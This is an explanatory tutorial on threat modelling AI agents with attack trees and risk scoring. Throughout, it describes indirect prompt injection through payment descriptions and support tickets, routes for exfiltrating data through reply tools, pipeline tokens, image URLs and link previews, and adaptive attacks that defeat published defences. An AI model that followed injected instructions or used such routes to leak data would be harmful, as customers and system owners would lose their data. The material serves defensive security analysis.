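# Attack trees, kill chains and blast-radius analysis for AI applications

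## The parts of an AI application that an attacker can use

Attack trees, kill chains and blast-radius analysis are methods for working out what an attacker could do to a computer system. An attack tree starts from a harm and breaks it down into the combinations of steps that would cause it. A kill chain describes an attack as a series of stages. Blast-radius analysis starts from something the attacker already controls and lists everything they could then read, change or stop. Each method first needs an accurate description of the system, which for an AI application includes parts that an ordinary website lacks.

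### From text to action

An AI application is a language model together with the software, data and permissions around it. The model takes in text and produces more text. The surrounding software assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions, the user's message and any relevant documents, and then handles the output.

In a plain chatbot, the software only shows the model's output to the user. In an agent, the model also chooses and carries out actions through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like look up an order, send a message or run a program. The software puts a description of each tool into the model's input. To use a tool, the model produces a request containing the tool's name and any details it needs, such as an order number. Ordinary code outside the model then runs the function, and the software adds the result to the model's next input.

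That ordinary code needs permission to do its work. Often it holds a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a user or program. In a cloud account it may instead run under a cloud role, an identity that a program or person can take on to get its permissions. Keeping the credential out of the model's text gives only limited protection, because someone who can steer the model's requests can use the permission without holding the credential.

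Credentials also tend to be easier for tools to reach than their owners intended. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that leaked live passwords during a routine code review, without any attack. It could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables on the computer instead.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI developer Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides such an application into five components: the program that the user works with (including the client that manages its connections), the model, the servers that offer tools, the external data stores and the authorization server. Huang and colleagues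 point out that user input in a classic web application passes through validation code before reaching a database, while in an MCP application it passes through the model, which is a weak filter, and then on to tool servers and outside systems. Tool descriptions can also come from strangers, because the server supplies them and the client copies them into the model's input. Five of the seven clients that Huang and colleagues tested had no static check on these descriptions.

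Engineers record such routes in a data flow diagram, which shows the people and systems outside the application, the programs that handle data, the places where data is stored, and an arrow for each movement between them. Lines across the arrows mark trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts that the owner trusts differently, such as the public internet and a company's server. At each boundary, the analyst asks who controls the data or requests crossing it and what the receiving part will do with them. In an AI application, arrows from the developer, the customer and an unknown web page may all end in the same block of text, with no dependable boundary separating their contents.

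### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if the model reads it in other content, such as a web page, an email or a file.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. When an application fetches documents for its model, an attacker can plant text where the application is likely to find it, without ever using the application. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person at the keyboard. The paper describes how an attacker could leave the text on a public page or in a code repository, send it by email, or persuade a user to paste it in. Greshake and colleagues also found that when Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page open in a user's browser, it read instructions that the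 user couldn't see.

An attacker can need very little access to an AI application. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Anyone who sends a customer money can write the transfer's description. The testers sent €0.02 and put an instruction in that field. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the software fetched the records, including the description, and placed them in the model's input. The assistant could then deliver a personalised phishing attack. The account comes from Blue41, a firm that sells protection for AI agents, but the mechanism is easy to follow on a data flow diagram, where the description field is an arrow from a stranger to the model. An analyst can overlook that arrow because it runs through the bank's own records.

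Indirect attacks also seem harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time. The two figures come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

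Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker enters text in a web form, and the database behind the form executes part of it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent defence. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between data and instructions.

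Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, made the missing separation measurable. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and an extra request *x*. In one run *x* stands among the instructions, and in another it stands in the data. A model *g* that separates the two should carry out *x* in the first run and merely process it in the second, so its outputs should differ. The separation score is the average difference:

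sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here D measures how far apart two output distributions are, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and request. A model that joins its two inputs into one string scores zero, because it receives the same text both times.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so a practical score checks answers for telltale words instead. One test asks for the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends with a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has followed a request in the data. The score counts only the cases in which the word appears when the request is among the instructions. It is the percentage of those cases in which the word does not appear when the request is in the data. Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% without special measures. Additional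 training raised the average score of the seven models that could undergo it from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of legitimate requests they carried out fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the definition is still useful.

Applications label each passage with a role, such as user or tool, and the label should settle how much authority the passage has. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to detect which role a passage had in a model's internal activity. In a case study on one model, the label made little difference. Passages in the style of a given role registered as that role with an average probability of 85% under the correct label, 83% with no label and 85% under a wrong one. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was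 lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Developers have nevertheless reduced attackers' success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a newer set of attacks from the same organisers. It puts the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Anthropic is comparing its own model with a competitor's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, and a bug bounty on agents in production use.

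An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker can repeat it many times. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker succeeded in only 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking, but with 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. Adding a check on tool results reduced that to 4 of 40. Anthropic points out that real attackers would seldom get so many tries at a known target without someone noticing.

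People disagree about whether anyone can ever close the gap. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) calls prevention impossible in the general case but grants that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter objects that the proof offered concerns a different kind of attack and that other model designs might keep instructions and data apart. The objection is fair, and David C is more cautious, writing that full mitigation may never come. The dispute changes little for an application that is running today. None of these results is a guarantee, so a prudent analyst assumes that an injection will succeed at some point and asks what happens next.

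### The confused deputy

An injected instruction can do little harm unless the application has permissions that the attacker lacks. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to it, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

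Hardy observes that the code that wrote the output was correct until the operators added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions by someone who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing file.

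Like the compiler, an agent has permissions from its owner and takes requests from whatever text reaches the model. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he thinks engineers cannot repair them the way they could repair the compiler. He therefore treats the worst case of an injection as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

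### An invented support assistant

The shop in this example does not exist. It sells goods online, and its support assistant, an agent, reads the tickets that customers send in. The assistant has three tools:

1. A look-up tool, which can read any of 200,000 customer records.
2. A reply tool, which writes to the ticket's sender.
3. A script tool, which runs short programs in a container, a closed-off environment for running software.

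The container can call only services in the shop's own cloud account. Its cloud role can read two things there, a store of help articles and a secrets store. The secrets store holds credentials, including a database password and a token for the build pipeline, the automated system that turns the developers' code into running software.

Each of those credentials works only from certain places. The database accepts connections only from the production network, the part of the shop's systems that serves live customers. The pipeline accepts its token only from inside the cloud account. The pipeline runs its jobs in the production network, with internet access, under a production-admin role.

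On a data flow diagram, one trust boundary separates the customer from the shop. The same customer sends the ticket across it and receives the reply. A second boundary surrounds the container, and a third surrounds the production network. The pipeline spans two zones because it accepts commands from anywhere in the cloud account that can present the token and runs them in production.

An instruction in a ticket is an indirect injection, because the shop sets the assistant's task and the ticket is content that the model reads while doing it. The instruction gives the attacker a foothold, meaning the first thing an attacker controls, which here is part of the model's input. At this point the attacker has no password and no cloud permission. The analysis has to determine which combinations of steps lead from the ticket to a harm, such as the theft of the customer records, what order those steps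 must happen in, and how far the foothold reaches under the shop's current permissions.

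## How to build an attack tree for an AI application

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a safe as an example. The harm, "open the safe", is the root of the tree, and below it are four ways to do it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Each of these can become a goal with its own branches. For instance, a thief can learn the combination by finding it written down or getting it from the owner. The branches end in leaves, steps that the analyst sees no need to break down further.

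The idea of an attack tree is older than Schneier's article. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces it to the threat logic trees that Weiss published in 1991, and credits the name "attack tree" to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues. The survey counts more than 30 methods for modelling attacks and defences, most of which extend Weiss's trees.

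### OR, AND and sequential AND

Each node in an attack tree needs a rule for how its children combine. At an OR node, the attacker needs only one child, as with the four ways into the safe. At an AND node, the attacker needs all of them. For example, a thief who wants to overhear the combination must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

Schneier marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one child is possible, and an AND node is possible only if every child is. In his sample tree for opening a safe, the two possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination. Analysts can test a proposed defence by changing the mark on a leaf and checking which attacks remain possible. They can also put costs or probabilities on the leaves.

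A plain AND doesn't specify the order of the steps, which is a problem when one step depends on another. A sequential AND, or SAND, requires its children to be completed in a fixed order. Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, give the example of an attacker who wants full control of a file server. The attacker could gain an ordinary user's rights and then exploit a flaw with those rights, which calls for a SAND. Alternatively, the attacker could exploit flaws in two components of the login system in either order, so a plain AND is enough.

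Authors do not mark these differences consistently. *Attack Trees* (Shostack, 2014) includes an outline of an attack on voting equipment with "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" as entries under the root, but the outline does not show whether the attacker needs one or both. Writing the rule beside every parent is the safest practice in an outline.

### A tree as a set of attacks

Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), gave the diagrams a precise meaning. They define an attack as a collection of leaves that together achieve the root, in which the same leaf may occur more than once. A tree stands for the set of all such attacks, which they call an attack suite. Write S(*n*) for the suite of a node *n*. A leaf has a suite with one attack, consisting of that leaf alone. The other nodes follow two rules:

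S(OR(*x*, *y*)) = S(*x*) ∪ S(*y*)

S(AND(*x*, *y*)) = { *a* ⊎ *b* : *a* ∈ S(*x*), *b* ∈ S(*y*) }

An OR node contains all of its children's attacks. An AND node contains every combination of one attack from each child, merged with ⊎ so that repeated steps are kept. In Mauw and Oostdijk's example, a diner wants a free lunch. One branch requires the diner to order a meal and to leave without paying, either through the bathroom window or by running. That branch contains two attacks, and the whole tree contains six.

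Under this definition, two trees with different shapes are equivalent if they have the same suite. Mauw and Oostdijk give two rewriting rules that turn any tree into a flat one, with every complete attack directly below the root. Two analysts who group their branches differently can therefore compare the flat versions to see whether they disagree. The definition ignores the order of steps. Jhawar and colleagues represent order by replacing each collection with a small graph whose arrows show which steps must come before others.

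### Fault trees and threat lists

Attack trees descend from fault trees, which Bell Labs introduced in 1961 to study ballistic missiles. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that the basic versions of the two are mathematically equivalent, using the example of a wooden gate. The gate can break if the planks rot, or if the hinges are iron, the air is humid and enough time passes. An intruder can break it by cracking the planks, or by dislodging the hinges if the alloy is fragile and the intruder has a crowbar and enough strength. Both trees have the form OR(*a*, AND(*b*, *c*, *d*)).

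The leaves of a fault tree are usually component failures that happen by chance, so a safety engineer wants the total probability that any of the alternatives occurs. In an attack tree, the attacker chooses which leaves to attempt, so a security analyst usually looks for the most promising attack. An AI agent can cause harm in both ways, since it can make a mistake unprompted or obey an attacker.

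A list of threats contains less information than either kind of tree. Huang and colleagues list the threats to applications that use the Model Context Protocol and give each a type, such as "tampering" for prompt injection and "elevation of privilege" for insecure plugin design. Such a list is a useful reminder, but it doesn't show whether a particular harm requires one threat or several together. In the invented shop, a successful injection and a tool with broad permissions would be separate entries, but an attacker needs both to extract customer records.

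### Building the tree from the harm down

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts attack trees to agents. (Van hamme and Vissers also wrote the account of the test at Bunq.) Its procedure starts from the damage to the business and works back to particular places in the system. The same order suits the shop's support assistant.

1. Choose the harm. The root should name an asset and what happens to it, because stealing, corrupting and blocking the same database take different steps. The shop's root is "customer records leave the company".
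2. Split the harm into objectives that must all succeed. Van hamme and colleagues use two for data theft: manipulating the model and moving the data out. The shop can start with the same pair.
3. List techniques for each objective. Published catalogues help here, such as those of MITRE and of OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks. To manipulate the model, an attacker can use direct or indirect prompt injection. To move data out, an attacker can have a tool send it, or have the model write a link or image whose web address contains it.
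4. Find the entry and exit points in the data flow diagram. Van hamme and colleagues call each one a vector, for example an indirect injection through a support email. The analyst follows every arrow that leads from a stranger to the model, and every arrow that leaves the company.

In the shop, the ticket is the entry point. The reply tool and the build pipeline are the two exits. The container is not an exit because it cannot reach the internet.

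Between the entry and the exits, the attacker also has to get hold of the records, and the shop's tools allow this in two ways. The finished tree looks like this:

- Customer records leave the company (SAND: all steps, in order)
  - *i*: the model follows an instruction in a ticket
  - The records go out (OR: either route)
    - Route A (SAND)
      - *a1*: the look-up tool returns other customers' records
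      - *a2*: the reply tool sends them to the ticket's sender
    - Route B (SAND)
      - *b1*: the script tool reads the pipeline token in the secrets store
      - *b2*: the pipeline accepts the token
      - *b3*: a pipeline job reads the records and sends them out

In Mauw and Oostdijk's terms, the suite has two attacks, {*i*, *a1*, *a2*} and {*i*, *b1*, *b2*, *b3*}. Each is an attack path, a complete set of steps from the foothold to the harm.

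Route A needs no credential and uses two tools roughly as intended. The attacker is the ticket's sender, so the reply tool writes to the attacker. The shop's developers might miss this and think the tool safe because it writes only to the sender. Route B is longer and works only because the container is inside the cloud account, where the pipeline accepts the token.

An attacker could try a shorter route by reading the database password from the secrets store and connecting to the database from the container. That fails because the container is outside the production network. Shostack advises marking such a branch as impossible and keeping it in the tree, so later readers can see that someone considered it. The mark also records an assumption, because the branch becomes possible again if an engineer later opens the database to the rest of the cloud account.

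The tree can now show what a change would achieve. Suppose the developers limit the look-up tool to the record of the customer who sent the ticket. Step *a1* becomes impossible, which closes route A but does not affect route B.

Short labels can hide the conditions a step depends on. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) therefore writes each goal as a pair ⟨ι, γ⟩, where ι describes the system before the step and γ describes it afterwards. For *b2*, ι would be "the attacker's script runs inside the cloud account and holds the token", and γ would be "the attacker controls a job in the production network". This label shows that an attacker who copies the token to a computer at home cannot take the step.

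### MATRA's ratings and the OpenClaw case

MATRA is a method for building and rating such trees. Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, handle files, browse the web, send messages and keep a long-term memory. In their example, a developer who runs an online booking platform alone instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent also reads and answers customers' support emails, and it can reach the platform's live database with credentials stored in its workspace. The scores are expert judgements about a plausible setup and do not come from attacks on a running system.

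The method has four stages. In the system analysis, the analyst draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets, of which this deployment has seven. In the impact assessment, the analyst picks credible sources of harm (here a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents). The system's owner then rates the damage if each asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low impact means a quick recovery, moderate impact means one that takes effort and extra resources, and high impact means major disruption or loss from which the business may never recover. The assessment produces nine harmful scenarios, eight of them high-impact.

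The third stage is the construction of the trees, and the fourth puts ratings on them. Each vector gets two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the vector requires, and residual success likelihood is the chance of success against the existing controls. A lookup table combines the two into a likelihood of low, moderate or high. The likelihood *L* of the whole scenario and its risk *R* then follow from

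*L* = min over objectives ( max over vectors in the objective )

*R* = *L* × *I*

where *I* is the impact, and low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3. The rule takes the highest rating within an objective because the attacker can choose the easiest vector. It takes the lowest across objectives because the attacker must achieve them all. This pair of operations meets Mauw and Oostdijk's condition for working up a tree from its leaves, so the result does not depend on how the analyst groups the branches.

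In the theft scenario, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The agent reads them, queries the customer database and sends the results out, either by running a command that contacts an outside server or by sending an email. It can also put an image in its Telegram reply with the data in the image's web address, which Telegram fetches automatically. A link can carry data in the same way, but Van hamme and colleagues assume that someone must click on it.

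With OpenClaw's default settings, both objectives and the impact rate high, which gives the maximum score of 9. The score stays at 9 when Van hamme and colleagues put the agent's commands in a container without network access. The container stops commands from contacting outside servers, but the tool that sends messages runs outside it, in a program called the gateway. OpenClaw's documentation confirms that the gateway stays on the host computer when the owner turns the sandbox on. The email and image exits therefore still rate high, and the rule uses the highest rating.

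To bring the score down to 3, the owner also has to restrict those exits. Van hamme and colleagues add a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites web addresses containing encoded data. Every exit then rates low. The injection still rates high, since the agent is supposed to read customers' emails. But the overall likelihood is that of the lowest-rated objective, so the score is 1 × 3 = 3.

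The drop in the score to 3 depends on some generous assumptions. A support agent has to answer customers, and the attacker is a customer. If the list of permitted recipients includes everyone who writes in, the agent can send the stolen records in an ordinary reply, as on the shop's route A. The score also depends on the attacker's skill. Under MATRA's tables, a highly capable attacker facing the same controls would have a moderate likelihood of success, which gives a score of 6.

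The unchanged 9 is also based on the assumption that the container can still reach the database. Van hamme and colleagues say elsewhere in the case that the tool needs this connection to work. Without it, the container could not read the records. This dependence is easy to miss because their tree has no separate objective for obtaining the data.

| Harm | Controls | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
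| Customer data stolen | Default settings | High | High | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | Container without network access | High | High | 9 |
| Customer data stolen | The same container, recipient limits and output cleaning | Low | High | 3 |
| Platform disrupted by heavy database queries | Default settings | High | High | 9 |
| Platform disrupted by heavy database queries | Limits on queries | Low | High | 3 |
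| Booking records corrupted by mistake | Default settings | Moderate | High | 6 |
| Booking records corrupted by mistake | Read-only database role | Low | High | 3 |

### Harm without an attacker

The last two rows of the table involve no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings that are more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the unpaid condition, so it also cancels paid bookings. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong.

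Van hamme and colleagues use the same kind of tree for database corruption caused by a model's mistake. The tree has two objectives: "unexpected model behaviour", which replaces "manipulating the model", and the faulty action taking effect. Both must happen, because an invalid or read-only command would not corrupt any data. They also replace capability fit with an inherent likelihood of error, which they rate as moderate for the model's mistake. They rate the action as high because the agent can write to the database without restriction. The score uses the lower of the two ratings, so it is 2 × 3 = 6.

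A read-only database role brings the action down to low and the score to 3, but it would also prevent the agent from making the database change the developer asked for. Van hamme and colleagues suggest having a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent. The agent can then still make the change, but this approach relies on the person noticing a missing condition.

The score of 6 is debatable because the scenario uses the highest impact from any source, including attackers, while the impact assessment rates accidental corruption of the database as moderate. With a moderate impact, the scores would be 4 and 2, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact numbers.

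Real agents also cause harm without an attacker, as the coding assistant did when it leaked live passwords during a routine review, so the shop's tree needs a branch for accidents. The assistant might confuse two customers with similar names and send one of them the other's record. This would follow route A, with a mistake in place of the injection, and would probably expose only one record, whereas an attacker would try to get many. A read-only role would not prevent it, because the look-up tool only needs to read.

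### What a tree leaves out

An attack tree includes only the attacks its author thought of. Schneier concedes that an author can always forget one, and he recommends passing the tree to someone else and repeating the process, possibly over several months. Shostack is more doubtful, because nobody knows how many children a node should have, so an analyst has no clear point at which to stop. His example of an attack that an analyst could easily miss is a thief freezing a safe with liquid nitrogen and then hitting it with a hammer.

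Group work helps more with finding threats than with arranging them. Shostack describes a team that collected threats to elections by reading, brainstorming and doing its own research. The team tried to sort them into a tree in a facilitated group session but failed, and individuals had to organise the material.

OpenClaw provides a more recent example of a missed detail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that under OpenClaw's default Telegram settings, a link can leak data without a click. The app fetches the page to show a preview, and the request carries any data contained in the link's address. MATRA's tree includes the link but rates it as needing a click. Correcting this does not change the theft score, because theft through images already rates high. But an owner who had blocked only emails and images would have underestimated the remaining risk from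 links. OpenClaw has a setting that turns the previews off.

Specialists can miss such routes too. Willison (2024) wrote in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that he had not thought of link previews as a way to leak data until he read about them in Slack and Discord.

Van hamme and colleagues accept that the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues limit a tree's completeness, but they argue that a tree makes gaps easy to locate because the analyst can see at once which objectives and harms a newly discovered technique affects. This is true of link previews. They belong under moving data out, so an analyst with a tree, unlike one with a flat list, knows to revisit the scenarios in which credentials, source code or customer data leave through Telegram.

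However, the reply helps only after someone has found the technique. Until then, nothing in the tree shows that it is missing. The reply also assumes that the tree already has the right harms and objectives. If nobody has drawn a tree for corrupted records, a new way of corrupting them can't be added as a branch.

MATRA's formula takes the highest rating among alternatives and the lowest across required objectives. Leaving out an alternative can therefore only make the result too low, while leaving out a required objective can only make it too high. Forgetting an alternative is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a system look safer than it is. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may also underestimate the combined risk of several moderate paths, and they recommend looking at all the feasible vectors alongside the easiest one.

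Audinot and colleagues propose checking a tree against a separate model of the system, which lists its possible states and the moves between them. The check can expose a branch the analyst forgot, but only if the model includes the relevant behaviour. For example, it would find the link-preview branch only if the modeller had included the messaging app's automatic requests. The shop would have the same problem if it began posting ticket summaries to a staff chat app, because each link preview would create a new way for customer data to leave the system, which the current data flow diagram doesn't show.

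## Putting likelihoods on an attack tree

The shop's attack tree shows two ways an attacker could get the customer records out, but not how likely either one is to work. It also can't show how much a partial fix would help, because each leaf is either possible or impossible. An analyst can estimate both by giving each leaf a probability and working up to the root.

### The rules for AND and OR

At an AND or SAND node, every child must succeed, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. At an OR node, the attacker fails only if every child fails, so the analyst multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one:

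P(AND) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Both rules assume that the children are independent, meaning that the success of one does not change the chance of another.

The probabilities below are invented. They represent the estimates of an analyst who has the shop's data flow diagram but has not yet checked the live settings.

| Leaf | Step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
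| *i* | The model follows an instruction in a ticket | 0.10 |
| *a1* | The look-up tool returns other customers' records | 0.9 |
| *a2* | The reply tool sends them to the ticket's sender | 0.8 |
| *b1* | The script tool reads the pipeline token | 0.5 |
| *b2* | The pipeline accepts the token | 0.4 |
| *b3* | A pipeline job reads the records and sends them out | 0.5 |

The calculation runs from the leaves to the root:

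- Route A: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Route B: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10
- Either route: 1 − (0.28 × 0.90) = 0.748
- Root: 0.10 × 0.748 ≈ 0.075

If the developers restrict the look-up tool to the sender's own orders, the analyst lowers *a1* from 0.9 to 0.05 to allow for a possible flaw in the restriction. The likelihood of route A then falls to 0.04, the chance that at least one route succeeds falls to 0.136, and the likelihood of the root falls to 0.014.

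### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one ticket. If each injection attempt independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* tickets succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 tickets, the injection leaf's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.878, and the root's probability rises to 0.878 × 0.748 = 0.657.

| Change to the shop | Root, one ticket | Root, 20 tickets |
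|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.657 |
| Halve the injection rate to 0.05 | 0.037 | 0.480 |
| Restrict look-ups to the sender's own orders | 0.014 | 0.119 |

Halving the injection rate halves the risk from a single ticket, but it removes only about a quarter of the risk from 20 tickets. Restricting look-ups removes 82% of the risk in both cases.

The difference arises because repetition affects only the injection. The 0.4 at *b2* is the analyst's confidence that the pipeline's settings allow the token, not the chance that the pipeline accepts it on a given try. The settings don't change between tries, so a pipeline that refuses the token once will refuse it all 20 times. Applying the repetition formula to the whole root would wrongly give about 0.79, and that figure would approach 1 as the number of tickets grew. The correct figure can never exceed 0.748, the chance that at least one route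 is open.

Real steps do not always divide so neatly. Step *a2* needs the model to pass the records to the reply tool, which it might do on one ticket but not the next. The more the later steps vary from ticket to ticket, the further the answer for 20 tickets moves from 0.66 towards 0.79.

### Steps that depend on each other

Both routes begin with the same injection, which the tree counts correctly because *i* appears only once, outside the OR. Mauw and Oostdijk's rewriting rules would let an analyst flatten the tree into two complete attacks, each with its own copy of *i*. Applying the OR rule to those attacks gives 1 − (1 − 0.072)(1 − 0.010) ≈ 0.081 instead of 0.075, because it counts one injection as two independent ones. Repeated leaves don't cause this problem under MATRA's rule of taking the highest and lowest ratings, but an analyst using probabilities has to check for them.

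Steps can also share a cause. A team that gives its container too many permissions may well have been careless with its pipeline too. If the analyst estimated the three steps of route B separately, multiplying the estimates gives 0.10, but the chance that all three are open could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, depending on how the steps are correlated.

In the shop as it stands, how the later steps are linked hardly matters, because route A is so likely that the root probability for one ticket stays between 0.07 and 0.10 regardless. Once the developers restrict look-ups, most of the remaining risk comes from route B, and the range becomes much wider. For 20 tickets, the root probability could be as high as 0.40, compared with 0.119 if the steps are assumed to be independent.

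Analysts usually address this by estimating the likelihood of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. For *b2*, the analyst would ask how likely the pipeline is to accept the token in a shop whose container can already read it. The analyst can then multiply the likelihoods along a route even if its steps aren't independent, although the two routes may still be correlated.

### Measured rates of injection

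Engineers can assign many leaves a likelihood close to 0 or 1 by reading the configuration. Other leaves depend on expert judgement, as all of MATRA's do. Published measurements exist for the injection leaf.

The security firm Gray Swan, which organised the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, also supplies the benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security also quotes single-attempt rates of 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark.

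Older results cover longer series of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that "very strong" attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

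These series make it possible to check the repetition formula. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from each single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
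| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, most of all for the long series, probably because some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. The success rate is then 10% after one attempt and still 10% after 20.

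The same could be true of the shop. If the analyst's 0.10 means a one-in-ten chance that the assistant is an easy target, 20 tickets are no more dangerous than one, and the root stays at 0.075. If each ticket has an independent 0.10 chance of success, the root is 0.657. The measurements suggest a value between the two, though an attacker who learns from each reply could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

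### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A measured rate also depends on how hard the testers try. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested the defence against a fixed list of known attacks or with automated methods not adapted to it.

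Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence. Their automated attacks repeatedly generate new wordings, score the results, keep the best and revise the method. One version uses the model's gradients, another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and a third searches by having a model vary earlier attempts. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

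Attacks succeeded far more often than in the original results. Spotlighting, which uses markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, both had attack success rates as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks, but above 95% with the adaptive search. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

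Separate detectors did little better. The search beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless task and checks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with it. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

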